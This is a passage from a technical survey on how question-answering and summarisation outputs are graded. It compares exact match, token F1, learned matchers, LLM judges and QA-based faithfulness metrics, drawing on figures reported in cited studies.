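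Differences in style can therefore look like differences in ability. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports token F1 for GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, using three prompts. The average was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a third that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole difference to answer length.

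### Answer equivalence

Matching also makes mistakes on copied spans, though they matter less there. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, collected 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers that did not exactly match a reference. Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the system's answer. An answer counted as equivalent if it met two conditions:

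- It contains at least the relevant information in the reference.
- It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

Whether an answer is judged equivalent to another can depend on which one is the reference. One question asks which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, and the reference is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" because it adds relevant information. If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would leave out the medication, but token F1 would be the same.

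Raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84). Some pairs show how little a particular F1 value means. When asked what besides sunny days is typical of Southern California's weather, a system answered "rain" where the reference was "infrequent rain", and scored 0.67. "Secondary school" scored 0.8 against "secondary school teachers", but the missing word is harmless because the question asks what type of teachers are retiring. "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same length.

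Bulian and colleagues then trained a BERT model on 9,090 of the rated examples to predict whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The model, called BEM (BERT matching), agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of the test examples. Token F1 agreed on 76.0% when a score of at least 0.5 counted as equivalent, and on 82.9% with the cutoff that worked best on the training data.

BEM's input does not include the passage, because adding it slightly lowered accuracy, so BEM cannot check whether the passage supports an answer. In a small experiment with systems that write their own answers, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepted added details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, that the available text did not support. Annotators mark the same kinds of additions in XSum summaries as extrinsic hallucinations.

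For systems that copy spans, the simple scores were still good enough to produce the right ranking:

| System | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | BEM (%) | Human verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |

Exact match was 7 to 12 points too low, but the three systems rank in the same order in every column. This is a fairly easy test, since BiDAF is far behind and the other two are almost tied. The scores are also higher because SQuAD has multiple references per question. With only one, Luke's F1 falls from 95.0% to 87.3%.

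### Correct answers that matching rejects

The ranking no longer holds when some systems copy answers and others write them. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with short reference answers and no passages. They judged each distinct answer themselves, using a search engine and without knowing which system had produced it. Ten systems looked up passages in Wikipedia. The other two, both versions of OpenAI's instruction-trained model InstructGPT, answered from memory.

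| System | Exact match (%) | BEM (%) | Human verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, which copies spans | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.8 |
| EMDR², which looks up passages and writes an answer | 53.2 | 64.5 | 73.1 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in prompt | 33.9 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 63.5 | 71.4 |

EMDR² scored highest of the 12 systems by exact match, but human graders scored InstructGPT with examples highest. DPR, the system that copies spans, gained the least from human grading. The examples in InstructGPT's prompt raised its exact match by 21 points but its human score by only 4, so they mainly taught it the expected format.

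Across all 12 systems, Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.23 for exact match, 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT was asked to judge whether each answer was correct, given the question and the reference.

Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. About half (50.3%) gave the reference answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "July 4, 1960" for "1960". About 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. For example, one reference gives Mexico's largest ethnic group as "K'iche" instead of Mestizos.

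The more flexible scores more often make the opposite mistake of accepting answers that people reject. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples. Kamalloo and colleagues classed 47 of these as unattributable, typically long statements with supplementary information. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. InstructGPT may have been more lenient because it was judging its own answers, but BEM, which had not written them, still accepted more than a third.

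Word-matching scores can misjudge answers even when models are given the passage, if the models still answer in their own words. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested eight models on four datasets that supply the relevant text and expect short answers. They judged 1,288 answers by hand, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.22 with exact match, 0.40 with token F1 and 0.85 with the best LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. In a typical failure, the reference is "93.5" and the model answers "93.5%".

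These correlations probably make exact match look worse than it is. One of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had no exact matches among the hand-judged answers, but it matched exactly on 61% of the questions in one dataset and 34% in another. A random sample would almost certainly have included some of those matches, so the hand-judged set seems to have left out many of the easy cases that exact match gets right.

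### When a detector only measures length

Grading errors also affect research on hallucination detectors. A typical detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and researchers test whether wrong answers get higher scores than correct ones. They often label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined how this labeling affects the results. They call any wrong answer a hallucination, whether or not there is a source.

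Three volunteers first checked 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well with one another (kappa 0.80). The table compares their verdicts with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

| Score | Precision: share of flagged answers that were wrong | Recall: share of wrong answers flagged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
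| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

ROUGE is described in the paper's abstract as having high recall and very low precision, but in a later section as having high precision and missing many errors. The table supports the abstract, since ROUGE caught nearly every wrong answer but most of the answers it flagged were correct.

The table's "agreement" figures are consistent with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and not with percentages of answers. If so, all the numbers in the table fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, in which ROUGE flagged 167 answers, the judge flagged 91, and each caught 67 of the wrong ones. On those counts, ROUGE would have matched the human verdict on 48.5% of the answers and the judge on 86.5%.

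Neither figure is typical of NQ-Open, because Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the two scores disagreed. The counts imply that the scores disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. Selecting answers this way is sensible for studying how ROUGE fails, but it probably makes ROUGE's agreement with people look worse than it would on a random sample.

Most of ROUGE's mistakes come from its treatment of length. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, ROUGE-L F1 is 2 / (n + 1), which is below 0.3 for any answer of six words or more. Janiak and colleagues give the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". A 12-word sentence that names Jane Austen and gives the correct year scores 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes as correct.

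A detector can therefore do well on ROUGE's labels just by flagging long answers. Janiak and colleagues measured this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open:

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
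| Answer length | Number of words or word pieces | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of the model's internal states across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

On ROUGE's labels, length alone beats the three real detectors and semantic entropy comes last. On the judge's labels, semantic entropy comes first.

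The paper's headline result is that detectors' measured performance fell by up to 45.9%. That figure is perplexity's drop from 0.852 to 0.584 as a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original score, the drop is about 31%. It is also the most extreme case among the established detectors. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, perplexity fell only from 0.709 to 0.700, and two other detectors scored higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. The judge also makes mistakes. About a quarter of the answers it flagged in the human check were correct.

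*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that ROUGE and BLEU, another word-overlap score, often disagree with each other and with a judge about which answers are correct. A researcher could therefore raise a preferred detector's ranking by choosing the score that favours it.

Janiak and colleagues also used SQuAD, but they gave the models the questions without the passages. According to the judge, the models answered 18% to 25% of the questions correctly. This setting tests the models' recall, so the results don't show whether detectors can recognise an answer that a passage does not support.

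### Correct answers and grounded answers

SQuAD with its passages removed and NQ-Open measure only whether an answer is correct. Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, measured correctness and grounding separately. In their main example, a user asks where the band One Direction is from, and the reference answer is "London, England". GPT-3.5 gives that answer but also mentions Mullingar, in Ireland. One member is from there, but the passage does not say so, so the response is correct but only partly grounded.

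Annotators judged the correctness of 1,200 answers from four models and accepted 961. Exact match scored only 22% of those 961 as correct, along with one of the 239 that annotators rejected. Adlakha and colleagues suggest using only the recall part of token F1. Recall had a correlation of 0.60 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.27 for exact match, 0.47 for full token F1 and 0.67 for GPT-4 as a judge.

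Using recall instead of exact match can reverse a ranking. On questions from the dataset behind NQ-Open, Llama 2 had an exact match of 0.6% and a recall of 59.3%, while a smaller system trained for the task had 46.6% and 54.5%. However, recall only removes the penalty for extra words. In the voting example, both answers get 0.5, because one contains only "9,227" from the reference and the other contains only "votes".

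To judge grounding, the same annotators compared answers with a passage that contained the relevant information. Of 544 answers, they found 85.3% fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported. The best simple score for grounding was the share of the answer's words that occur in the passage, which ignores the reference. Its correlation with the annotators' judgments was 0.50, close to GPT-4's 0.55.

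This share is the same as the coverage that Ladhak and colleagues used to measure copying in summaries, so it has the same weakness. Adlakha and colleagues infer a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness from comparing GPT-3.5 with Flan-T5, a model trained on many question-answering datasets. GPT-3.5 had higher recall, but only 65.5% of its words came from the passage, compared with 94.0% for Flan-T5. Some of that gap must be ordinary paraphrase, because three of the four models had shares below 70% on this dataset, while people found 85.3% of all the answers they checked fully supported.

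A response can also score 0 against the reference without making any unsupported claim. When Adlakha and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the passage did not contain the answer, GPT-3.5 said it for 47.4% of the questions whose passage did contain the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a more direct test in *Cited but Unused* by altering the passages. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages it had received, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false date, its answer is grounded but wrong. If it repeats the original date, its answer may well be correct, but the passages no longer support it. A score based on the original reference would reward the unsupported answer and penalise the grounded one.

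Across six models, the share of answers that kept the original value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Models may therefore be less likely to follow a passage when it is obviously wrong, so these rates may not apply to ordinary passages.

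With the original passages, the same answers would count as grounded under the usual definition, because the passages support them. Abbas and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a citation is faithful only if the cited passage also influenced the answer. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to detect when a document has changed, but a reader who only wants to check a claim can do so whether or not the passage influenced the answer.

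### When exact match is enough

Exact match still has advantages. It takes almost no computation and gives the same result each time it is run on the same answers, whereas judges can give the same answer different verdicts on different runs. It also rarely accepts a wrong answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a human check in which exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule based on containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

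The results for InstructGPT show that exact match can reject different shares of systems' correct answers when their answer styles differ, so it can rank them wrongly. It works better when the answers have a common format. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, Llama saw five examples of brief answers and got 28.1% of NQ-Open right according to ROUGE and 29.2% according to the judge. For Mistral without examples, the figures were 7.8% and 39.0%.

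How well word-matching scores work also depends on the type of answer. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset about local knowledge, reports that most automatic scores correlate very highly with human judgement when they rank whole systems on text questions, probably because many of the answers are names. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) used token F1 instead of a judge to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, a task that had taken 120 of the 136 judge calls per question. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, where answers are short names. On MS MARCO, where wording varies more, it lowered AUROC by 0.149 and 0.131 for two of the models.

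Another option is to set the answer format in advance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had "entire_limb". The test now gives models a list of options for the affected questions and still requires an exact match. On one question, the number of models marked correct rose from none to 27 out of 28. Some had presumably known the answer and worded it differently, but the list may also have made the question easier.

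When the format has to stay open, Ho and colleagues suggest using a judge only for answers that fail exact match. This saves money and loses little accuracy, because the answers that exact match accepts are nearly always correct. But the judge still decides all the difficult cases, and *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* warns that lenient instructions to a judge can reverse the ranking of the systems it grades.

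## Tests of question-answering metrics on summaries

Question answering can also check a summary without a reference. A program turns the summary into questions, looks for the answers in the source, and lowers the summary's score when those answers differ from the summary's. XSum's unsupported references cannot distort this score because the program doesn't use them. The program still has to determine whether two short answers match, which exact match and token F1 often get wrong. It also relies on several models that make mistakes.

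### From a summary to a score

In an example that Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) give in *QAFactEval*, an article says that the Knicks beat the Rockets, while a summary says that they beat the Bucks. Most question-answering metrics would check this summary in five steps, as Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) describe in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*:

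1. Select the names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. For each phrase, generate a question from the summary that the phrase answers, such as "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. Answer each question from the summary, and discard it if the answer is not the original phrase.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the source. Here the answer is "the Rockets".
5. Compare each of these answers with the original phrase on a scale from 0 to 1, and average the results.

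As a formula, this is:

score = (1 / n) × Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is a phrase from the summary, qᵢ is the question about it, A(qᵢ, D) is the model's answer from the source D, sim is the comparison method, and n is the number of questions. Developers often train the answering model on SQuAD 2.0 so that it can abstain when the source has no answer. An abstention normally scores 0.

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built QAGS, an early question-answering metric. It uses 20 questions per summary and compares answers by token F1. One of their examples is a summary of an article about a knife attack near London Bridge. The summary gets the attacker's first name and the location wrong, and says he had the fire extinguisher that a bystander had used against him. The token F1 scores below follow SQuAD's rules, which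 ignore "a" and "the".

| Question | Answer from article | Answer from summary | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |

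The average is 0.38. The questions expose the errors well, but the wrong name still earns half a point because the surname matches.

Their other example, a broadly faithful summary about DNA from mummified ibises in Egypt, averages 0.25, lower than the summary with the wrong attacker. The model answers one question correctly with "DNA samples", but answers "hatchery structures" when the same question is worded slightly differently. It finds no answer to a third. For the fourth, about where the birds were found, it answers "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both are correct, but they share no words. Wang and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so the full scores may differ, but the examples show how errors in the procedure can outweigh errors in a summary.

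### QAGS and the restored opening sentence

To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each sentence of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 239 XSum summaries. A summary's human score was the share of its sentences that a majority accepted. On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a correlation of 0.545 with these scores, far above the 0.297 of the best word-overlap metric. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.175, against 0.132 for the best word-overlap metric. With 239 summaries, the margin of error on the XSum correlation is roughly ±0.12, so QAGS's lead there could easily be due to chance.

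One might expect a better answering model to help. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of BERT:

| Answering model | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 (%) | Correlation, CNN/DailyMail | Correlation, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.0 | 0.552 | 0.207 |
| BERT-large | 81.6 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| BERT-large, improved pretraining | 84.4 | 0.514 | 0.181 |

QAGS did best on both datasets with the question-answering model that had the lowest SQuAD score, although the differences are small. This is surprising because wrong answers were the most common problem in a manual check of 400 XSum questions. The model answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article, but only 1.75% from the summary. SQuAD is probably a poor guide to this task because it tests questions that people wrote about single Wikipedia paragraphs, while QAGS uses machine-written questions about whole news articles.

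Increasing the number of questions from 5 to 50 raised the correlation from 0.416 to 0.579 on CNN/DailyMail, but only from 0.156 to 0.177 on XSum.

Some of the gap between the datasets may come from the human scores. An XSum summary is a single sentence, so its score can only be 0 or 1. The crowdworkers also agreed less about XSum summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34, compared with 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail), and unreliable labels limit how closely any metric can track them.

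Wang and colleagues also put the BBC's opening sentence, which XSum uses as the reference, back at the top of each article. They did this because crowdworkers struggled to find errors in XSum summaries when so many details, such as first names, were missing from the article. Both the crowdworkers and QAGS used the restored version.

This changes what counts as a hallucination. If a model adds "2016" to a summary of the Goldsmith article, the restored sentence supports it and the summary can be faithful, but "Nigel" remains unsupported. The labels therefore show whether a summary agrees with the article the BBC published. They don't distinguish a lucky guess from a statement the model had evidence for. For the same reason, hallucination rates from these labels are not comparable with those from Maynez's annotators.

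The restored sentence also makes QAGS partly dependent on the reference again, because the answering model can take answers from it. This should have made the task easier, but the correlation was still only 0.175, so details missing from the source cannot fully explain why QAGS does badly on XSum.

### Conflicting results on XSum

*FEQA*, published the same year, describes a similar metric and reports a correlation of 0.32 with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. Its question generator learned from pairs of sentences and questions, such as "Sally was born in 1958" and "When was Sally born?" On XSum, none of the other scores tested correlated significantly with the judgements, including that of an entailment model (−0.06), which estimates whether one text implies another.

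Maynez and colleagues found nearly the opposite on their own XSum annotations. Their question-answering score correlated with faithfulness at only 0.044, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.431 for their entailment model. The two studies used different summaries and entailment models. Maynez and colleagues also generated only about 1.5 questions per summary, so one bad question could decide a summary's score.

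They suggest three reasons for the low correlation:

- The question generator had learned from text written by people, but had to work on the output of summarisation models.
- When a summary contains a hallucination, the generator can copy it into the question.
- Matching answers are weak evidence that a one-sentence summary is faithful.

One of their examples illustrates the last two. A summary attributes the collapse of a South Yorkshire coal mine to "the loss of a coal mine". The question is what type of mine has collapsed, and the article contains the expected answer, "coal", even though annotators marked hallucinations in the summary.

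Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *MQAG*, later ran several metrics on the same data. One of these was QuestEval, which Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuestEval*. It combines the score described above, which they call precision, with recall, the share of questions about the source that the summary can answer, weighted by importance:

QuestEval = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

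The table gives correlations with human judgements of faithfulness. MQAG is Manakul and colleagues' own metric, shown here in the version that uses SQuAD-style questions.

| Metric | QAGS annotations, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS annotations, XSum | Maynez's annotations, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.437 | 0.200 | 0.101 |
| FEQA | 0.322 | 0.283 | 0.297 |
| QuestEval | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.421 |
| Entailment model | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.362 |
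| MQAG | 0.519 | 0.407 | 0.324 |

On Maynez's annotations, every question-answering metric did better than 0.044, and QuestEval beat the entailment model. The very low figure therefore seems to reflect that implementation, not the whole approach. But no metric led on all three sets of annotations.

The same metric can get very different results on the same summaries. For the XSum summaries that Wang and colleagues annotated, Scialom and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 for QuestEval, Fabbri and colleagues report 0.23, and Manakul and colleagues report 0.17. For the CNN/DailyMail summaries, Fabbri and colleagues report 0.51 and Manakul and colleagues report 0.25. Different software versions or settings are a likely cause. Kamoi and colleagues describe a version of QuestEval that averages three comparison methods, whereas the original formula uses only token F1.

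Recall also makes QuestEval less suitable for measuring faithfulness, because a summary can be faithful and still leave out most of the article. Scialom and colleagues found that using precision alone raised the correlation from 0.290 to 0.327 on XSum and from 0.420 to 0.465 on SummEval.

Apart from ordinary mistakes by the models, the procedure can fail in at least five ways:

| Problem | Example | Effect |
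|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The source has "emergency responders" and the summary has "paramedics" | A faithful phrase loses points |
| No single correct answer | The birds were found in "six separate catacombs" and in "ancient Egypt" | A faithful phrase loses points |
| Unsupported premise | The question includes a detail that the summary invented | A faithful phrase loses points |
| Chance match | The expected answer is "coal", but the error is elsewhere in the sentence | The metric misses an error |
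| Error outside the selected phrases | The summary has "rejected" instead of "approved" | The metric may miss an error |

### Correct answers in different words

Paraphrase looks like the easiest of these problems to fix, since researchers can replace token F1 with a better metric. *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch and Roth, 2022) tests LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are. "Paramedics" and "emergency responders" score 0 on both exact match and token F1, but more than 0.6 on LERC. LERC still fails when the match requires outside knowledge. It scores "Barcelona" and "Luis Enrique's side" at only 0.18, although Enrique was the team's manager.

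One of the researchers labelled 600 pairs of answers by hand. Of these, 400 came from QAEval, a metric that compares summaries with references instead of sources. On the 200 QAEval pairs from SummEval, LERC, a learned method of comparing answers, classified 88.0% correctly, compared with 79.5% for token F1. On the 200 from TAC 2008, an older dataset, LERC got 85.0% right and token F1 84.0%. The remaining 200 pairs came from FEQA, which compares summaries with sources. There token F1 got 91.0% right and LERC 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. LERC was therefore clearly better in only one of the three tests. Deutsch and Roth attribute the FEQA result to summarisation models copying heavily from their sources, so that the answers usually share words.

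Replacing token F1 with LERC barely improved the metrics as a whole. On SummEval, QAEval's rank correlation with human judgements of individual summaries rose from 0.22 with token F1 to 0.24 with LERC. A version that accepted any answer without comparing it with anything reached 0.26. FEQA's correlation with faithfulness fell from 0.20 with token F1 to 0.18 with LERC.

Deutsch and Roth suggest that a better way of comparing answers has little room to improve results on SummEval. Its summaries average 4.7 out of 5 for consistency, so when the answering model finds an answer, it is usually the right one. Better comparison might still help on XSum summaries, which paraphrase much more and were in neither of their datasets.

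MQAG avoids comparing wordings altogether. It turns each question into a multiple-choice question with four options. A model then assigns a probability to each option, first after reading the source and then after reading the summary, and MQAG measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(option | source) − P(option | summary)|

MQAG score = 1 − average distance over all questions

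If one option is 70% likely given the source and a different option is 70% likely given the summary, with 10% for each of the others in both cases, the distance is 0.6 and the question contributes 0.4. "Paramedics" and "emergency responders" no longer have to share a word to match, because both texts can support the same option.

Manakul and colleagues also divided the XSum summaries into a less and a more abstractive half. On the QAGS annotations, MQAG's correlation fell from 0.431 on the less abstractive half to 0.328 on the more abstractive one, FEQA's from 0.296 to 0.163 and QuestEval's from 0.215 to 0.061. They conclude that comparing probabilities works better than comparing spans when summaries are abstractive. The QAGS metric also compares spans, but its correlation fell only from 0.190 to 0.184, and on Maynez's annotations it was higher for the more abstractive half. However, its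 correlations were low throughout, so they had little room to fall.

### How much better components can help

The strongest evidence for improving the components comes from Fabbri and colleagues, who built QAFactEval by testing alternatives for every step on Laban and colleagues' SummaC benchmark. The best combination reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the part of the benchmark they used for development. The table shows the effect of changing one component while keeping the others fixed.

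| Component | Choice in QAFactEval | Alternative | Balanced accuracy with alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | Noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4 |
| Question generator | BART, trained to turn sentences into questions | T5, trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA | 75.7 |
| Comparison of answers | Improved LERC | Token F1 | 71.7 |
| Handling of unanswerable questions | Discard if the summary has no answer, score 0 if the source has none | Neither rule | 67.4 |

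The method of comparing answers matters in QAFactEval, which seems to contradict Deutsch and Roth. But they used the original LERC, which scored about the same as token F1 in QAFactEval (71.8% and 71.7%). The improvement came from rebuilding LERC on a stronger language model.

Changing the answering model made the least difference, and Fabbri and colleagues conclude that answering ability is not the bottleneck. This holds only for extracting answers from the source, because they used the same model throughout to decide whether a question was answerable. Accuracy fell to 72.1% when they stopped giving unanswerable questions a score of 0, so the metric does depend on recognising when the source has no answer, the skill that SQuAD 2.0 added to the original dataset.

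QAFactEval's question generator performed best, although it was not the most fluent. Its questions averaged about 17 words or word pieces, compared with about 10 for the others, and copied more from the summary. In one summary, the former footballer Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the model answered from the article that "he shouldn't have been in the squad". This reasonable answer scored only 0.30. QAFactEval's generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The clumsy extra words led the model to "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1. Longer questions therefore reduce the problem of one question having several correct answers.

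Guessing gives 50% in these tests. On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment model without extra training for this task. Some of the improvement over QuestEval probably comes from QAFactEval leaving out recall. The improvement was much smaller on Maynez's XSum annotations, where QAFactEval reached 63.1% and QuestEval 61.9%. A metric based on word similarity scored higher than both on those annotations, at 68.8%.

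XSum was also harder in the correlation tests. QAFactEval had a correlation of 0.66 with FRANK's labels on CNN/DailyMail and 0.32 on XSum. For the summaries that Wang and colleagues annotated, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.44. These are much better than QAGS's original results, so better components help on XSum, but they do not eliminate the difference between the datasets.

### Questions that repeat the summary's errors

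Developers often present these metrics as a way to locate errors within a summary, since each question concerns a particular phrase. Kamoi and colleagues tested this claim on two datasets whose annotators had marked unsupported words: CLIFF and a set of BART summaries of XSum articles that Goyal and Durrett had annotated.

The baseline was a word lookup that accepts each noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in a summary if it occurs anywhere in the source. The comparison also included a detector by Goyal and Durrett that checks the grammatical relations between words. The table gives F1 scores for finding unfaithful phrases, using only phrases that both question-answering metrics had checked. F1 combines the share of flagged phrases that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful phrases that the method flagged.

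| Method | Goyal and Durrett's data, XSum | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lookup | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Goyal and Durrett's detector | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

The lookup beat both question-answering metrics on every dataset, although its lead over QAFactEval on Goyal and Durrett's data, which has only 46 test summaries, was not statistically significant. Unfaithful phrases are rare in CNN/DailyMail summaries (1.9% of all phrases), so every method scores low there. On XSum, the lookup benefits because most hallucinations are extrinsic and often use words that the article lacks. It would still accept "UKIP" in the summary that describes Goldsmith as the party's leader, since the article mentions UKIP.

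But the question-answering metrics were often good at classifying whole summaries. On Goyal and Durrett's data, both metrics clearly beat the lookup and the detector.

Kamoi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to premises that the questions take from the summary. In one example, a summary says that someone has been collecting matchbox labels for 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", a generator produces the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article mentions the labels but not the 15 years, so an accurate answering model should find no answer. The metric then gives "matchbox labels" a score of 0, although the article supports it.

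In CLIFF's unfaithful XSum summaries, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained at least one word that annotators had marked as an extrinsic error, compared with 44.8% of QuestEval's shorter questions. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 11.1% and 9.1%. These questions do not always have false premises, because Kamoi and colleagues counted words with CLIFF's "world knowledge" label as extrinsic. A question about who killed Khalil Dale "in Pakistan" would be counted as containing an extrinsic error, even though the location is correct.

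The 93.1% measures how common these premises are, not how much harm they do. QAFactEval correctly accepted faithful phrases almost as often when their questions contained an extrinsic error (63.8%) as when they contained no error (65.4%). The gap was much larger for QAFactEval on CLIFF's CNN/DailyMail summaries (65.4% and 92.8%) and for QuestEval on CLIFF's XSum summaries (30.5% and 56.0%). These comparisons may exaggerate the effect of the errors, because the questions without errors include all those about faithful summaries, which may be easier to check.

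An unsupported premise in a question doesn't hurt the verdict on the whole summary, because it can only come from a summary that already contains an error. It may even help, since one invented detail can lower the scores of several phrases. But the score is then a poor measure of how much of the summary is wrong, which may be why QAFactEval's correlation with Maynez's word-level annotations was only 0.29, compared with 0.45 for QuestEval in the same test.

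Shorter questions contain fewer premises but are often too vague. In another example, a summary correctly says that there was heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one answer in the summary, but the article also mentions Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the model outputs those instead, the metric marks "Cambridgeshire" as wrong.

To test whether better questions would solve this, Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 CLIFF summaries and gave them to QAFactEval's answering model. Each phrase had a short and a long question, and often others of intermediate length. None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatically generated questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but this required already knowing which phrases were faithful.

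This experiment replaced only the question generator. The researchers considered having people answer the questions too, but found that the task made little sense when a question contained an invented detail. A perfect answering model would have the same difficulty, because correctly labeling the question unanswerable wouldn't show which part of the summary is wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues therefore recommend entailment models. They argue that a question that includes nearly everything in a sentence is a roundabout way of asking whether the source entails that sentence.

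### Errors that the questions miss

Unsupported premises tend to lower an unfaithful summary's score, but chance matches tend to raise it. If a summary says that the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine, as in FRANK's example, the question might be "What did the FDA reject?" A good model would abstain because the FDA approved the vaccine, but a model that mainly looks for something connected with the FDA would answer "the Ebola vaccine", which matches the summary perfectly. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions exposed the same weakness.

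Scialom and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by also training QuestEval's answering model on questions paired with unrelated passages. This raised the correlation on XSum only from 0.285 to 0.304. Unrelated passages are probably too easy, since in the difficult cases the article contains the expected words but says something different about them.

The verb in the FDA example is also outside the phrases these metrics select. In the data Kamoi and colleagues used, 25% to 29% of the unsupported words were outside any name or noun phrase. That figure overstates the problem, because many of these words were prepositions, auxiliary verbs or punctuation marks next to a noun that the metric would check anyway. Main verbs made up about a quarter of the words outside these phrases, or 6% to 7% of all unsupported words. A metric can catch a wrong verb only indirectly, when the verb appears in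 a question about something else and the answering model detects the false premise.

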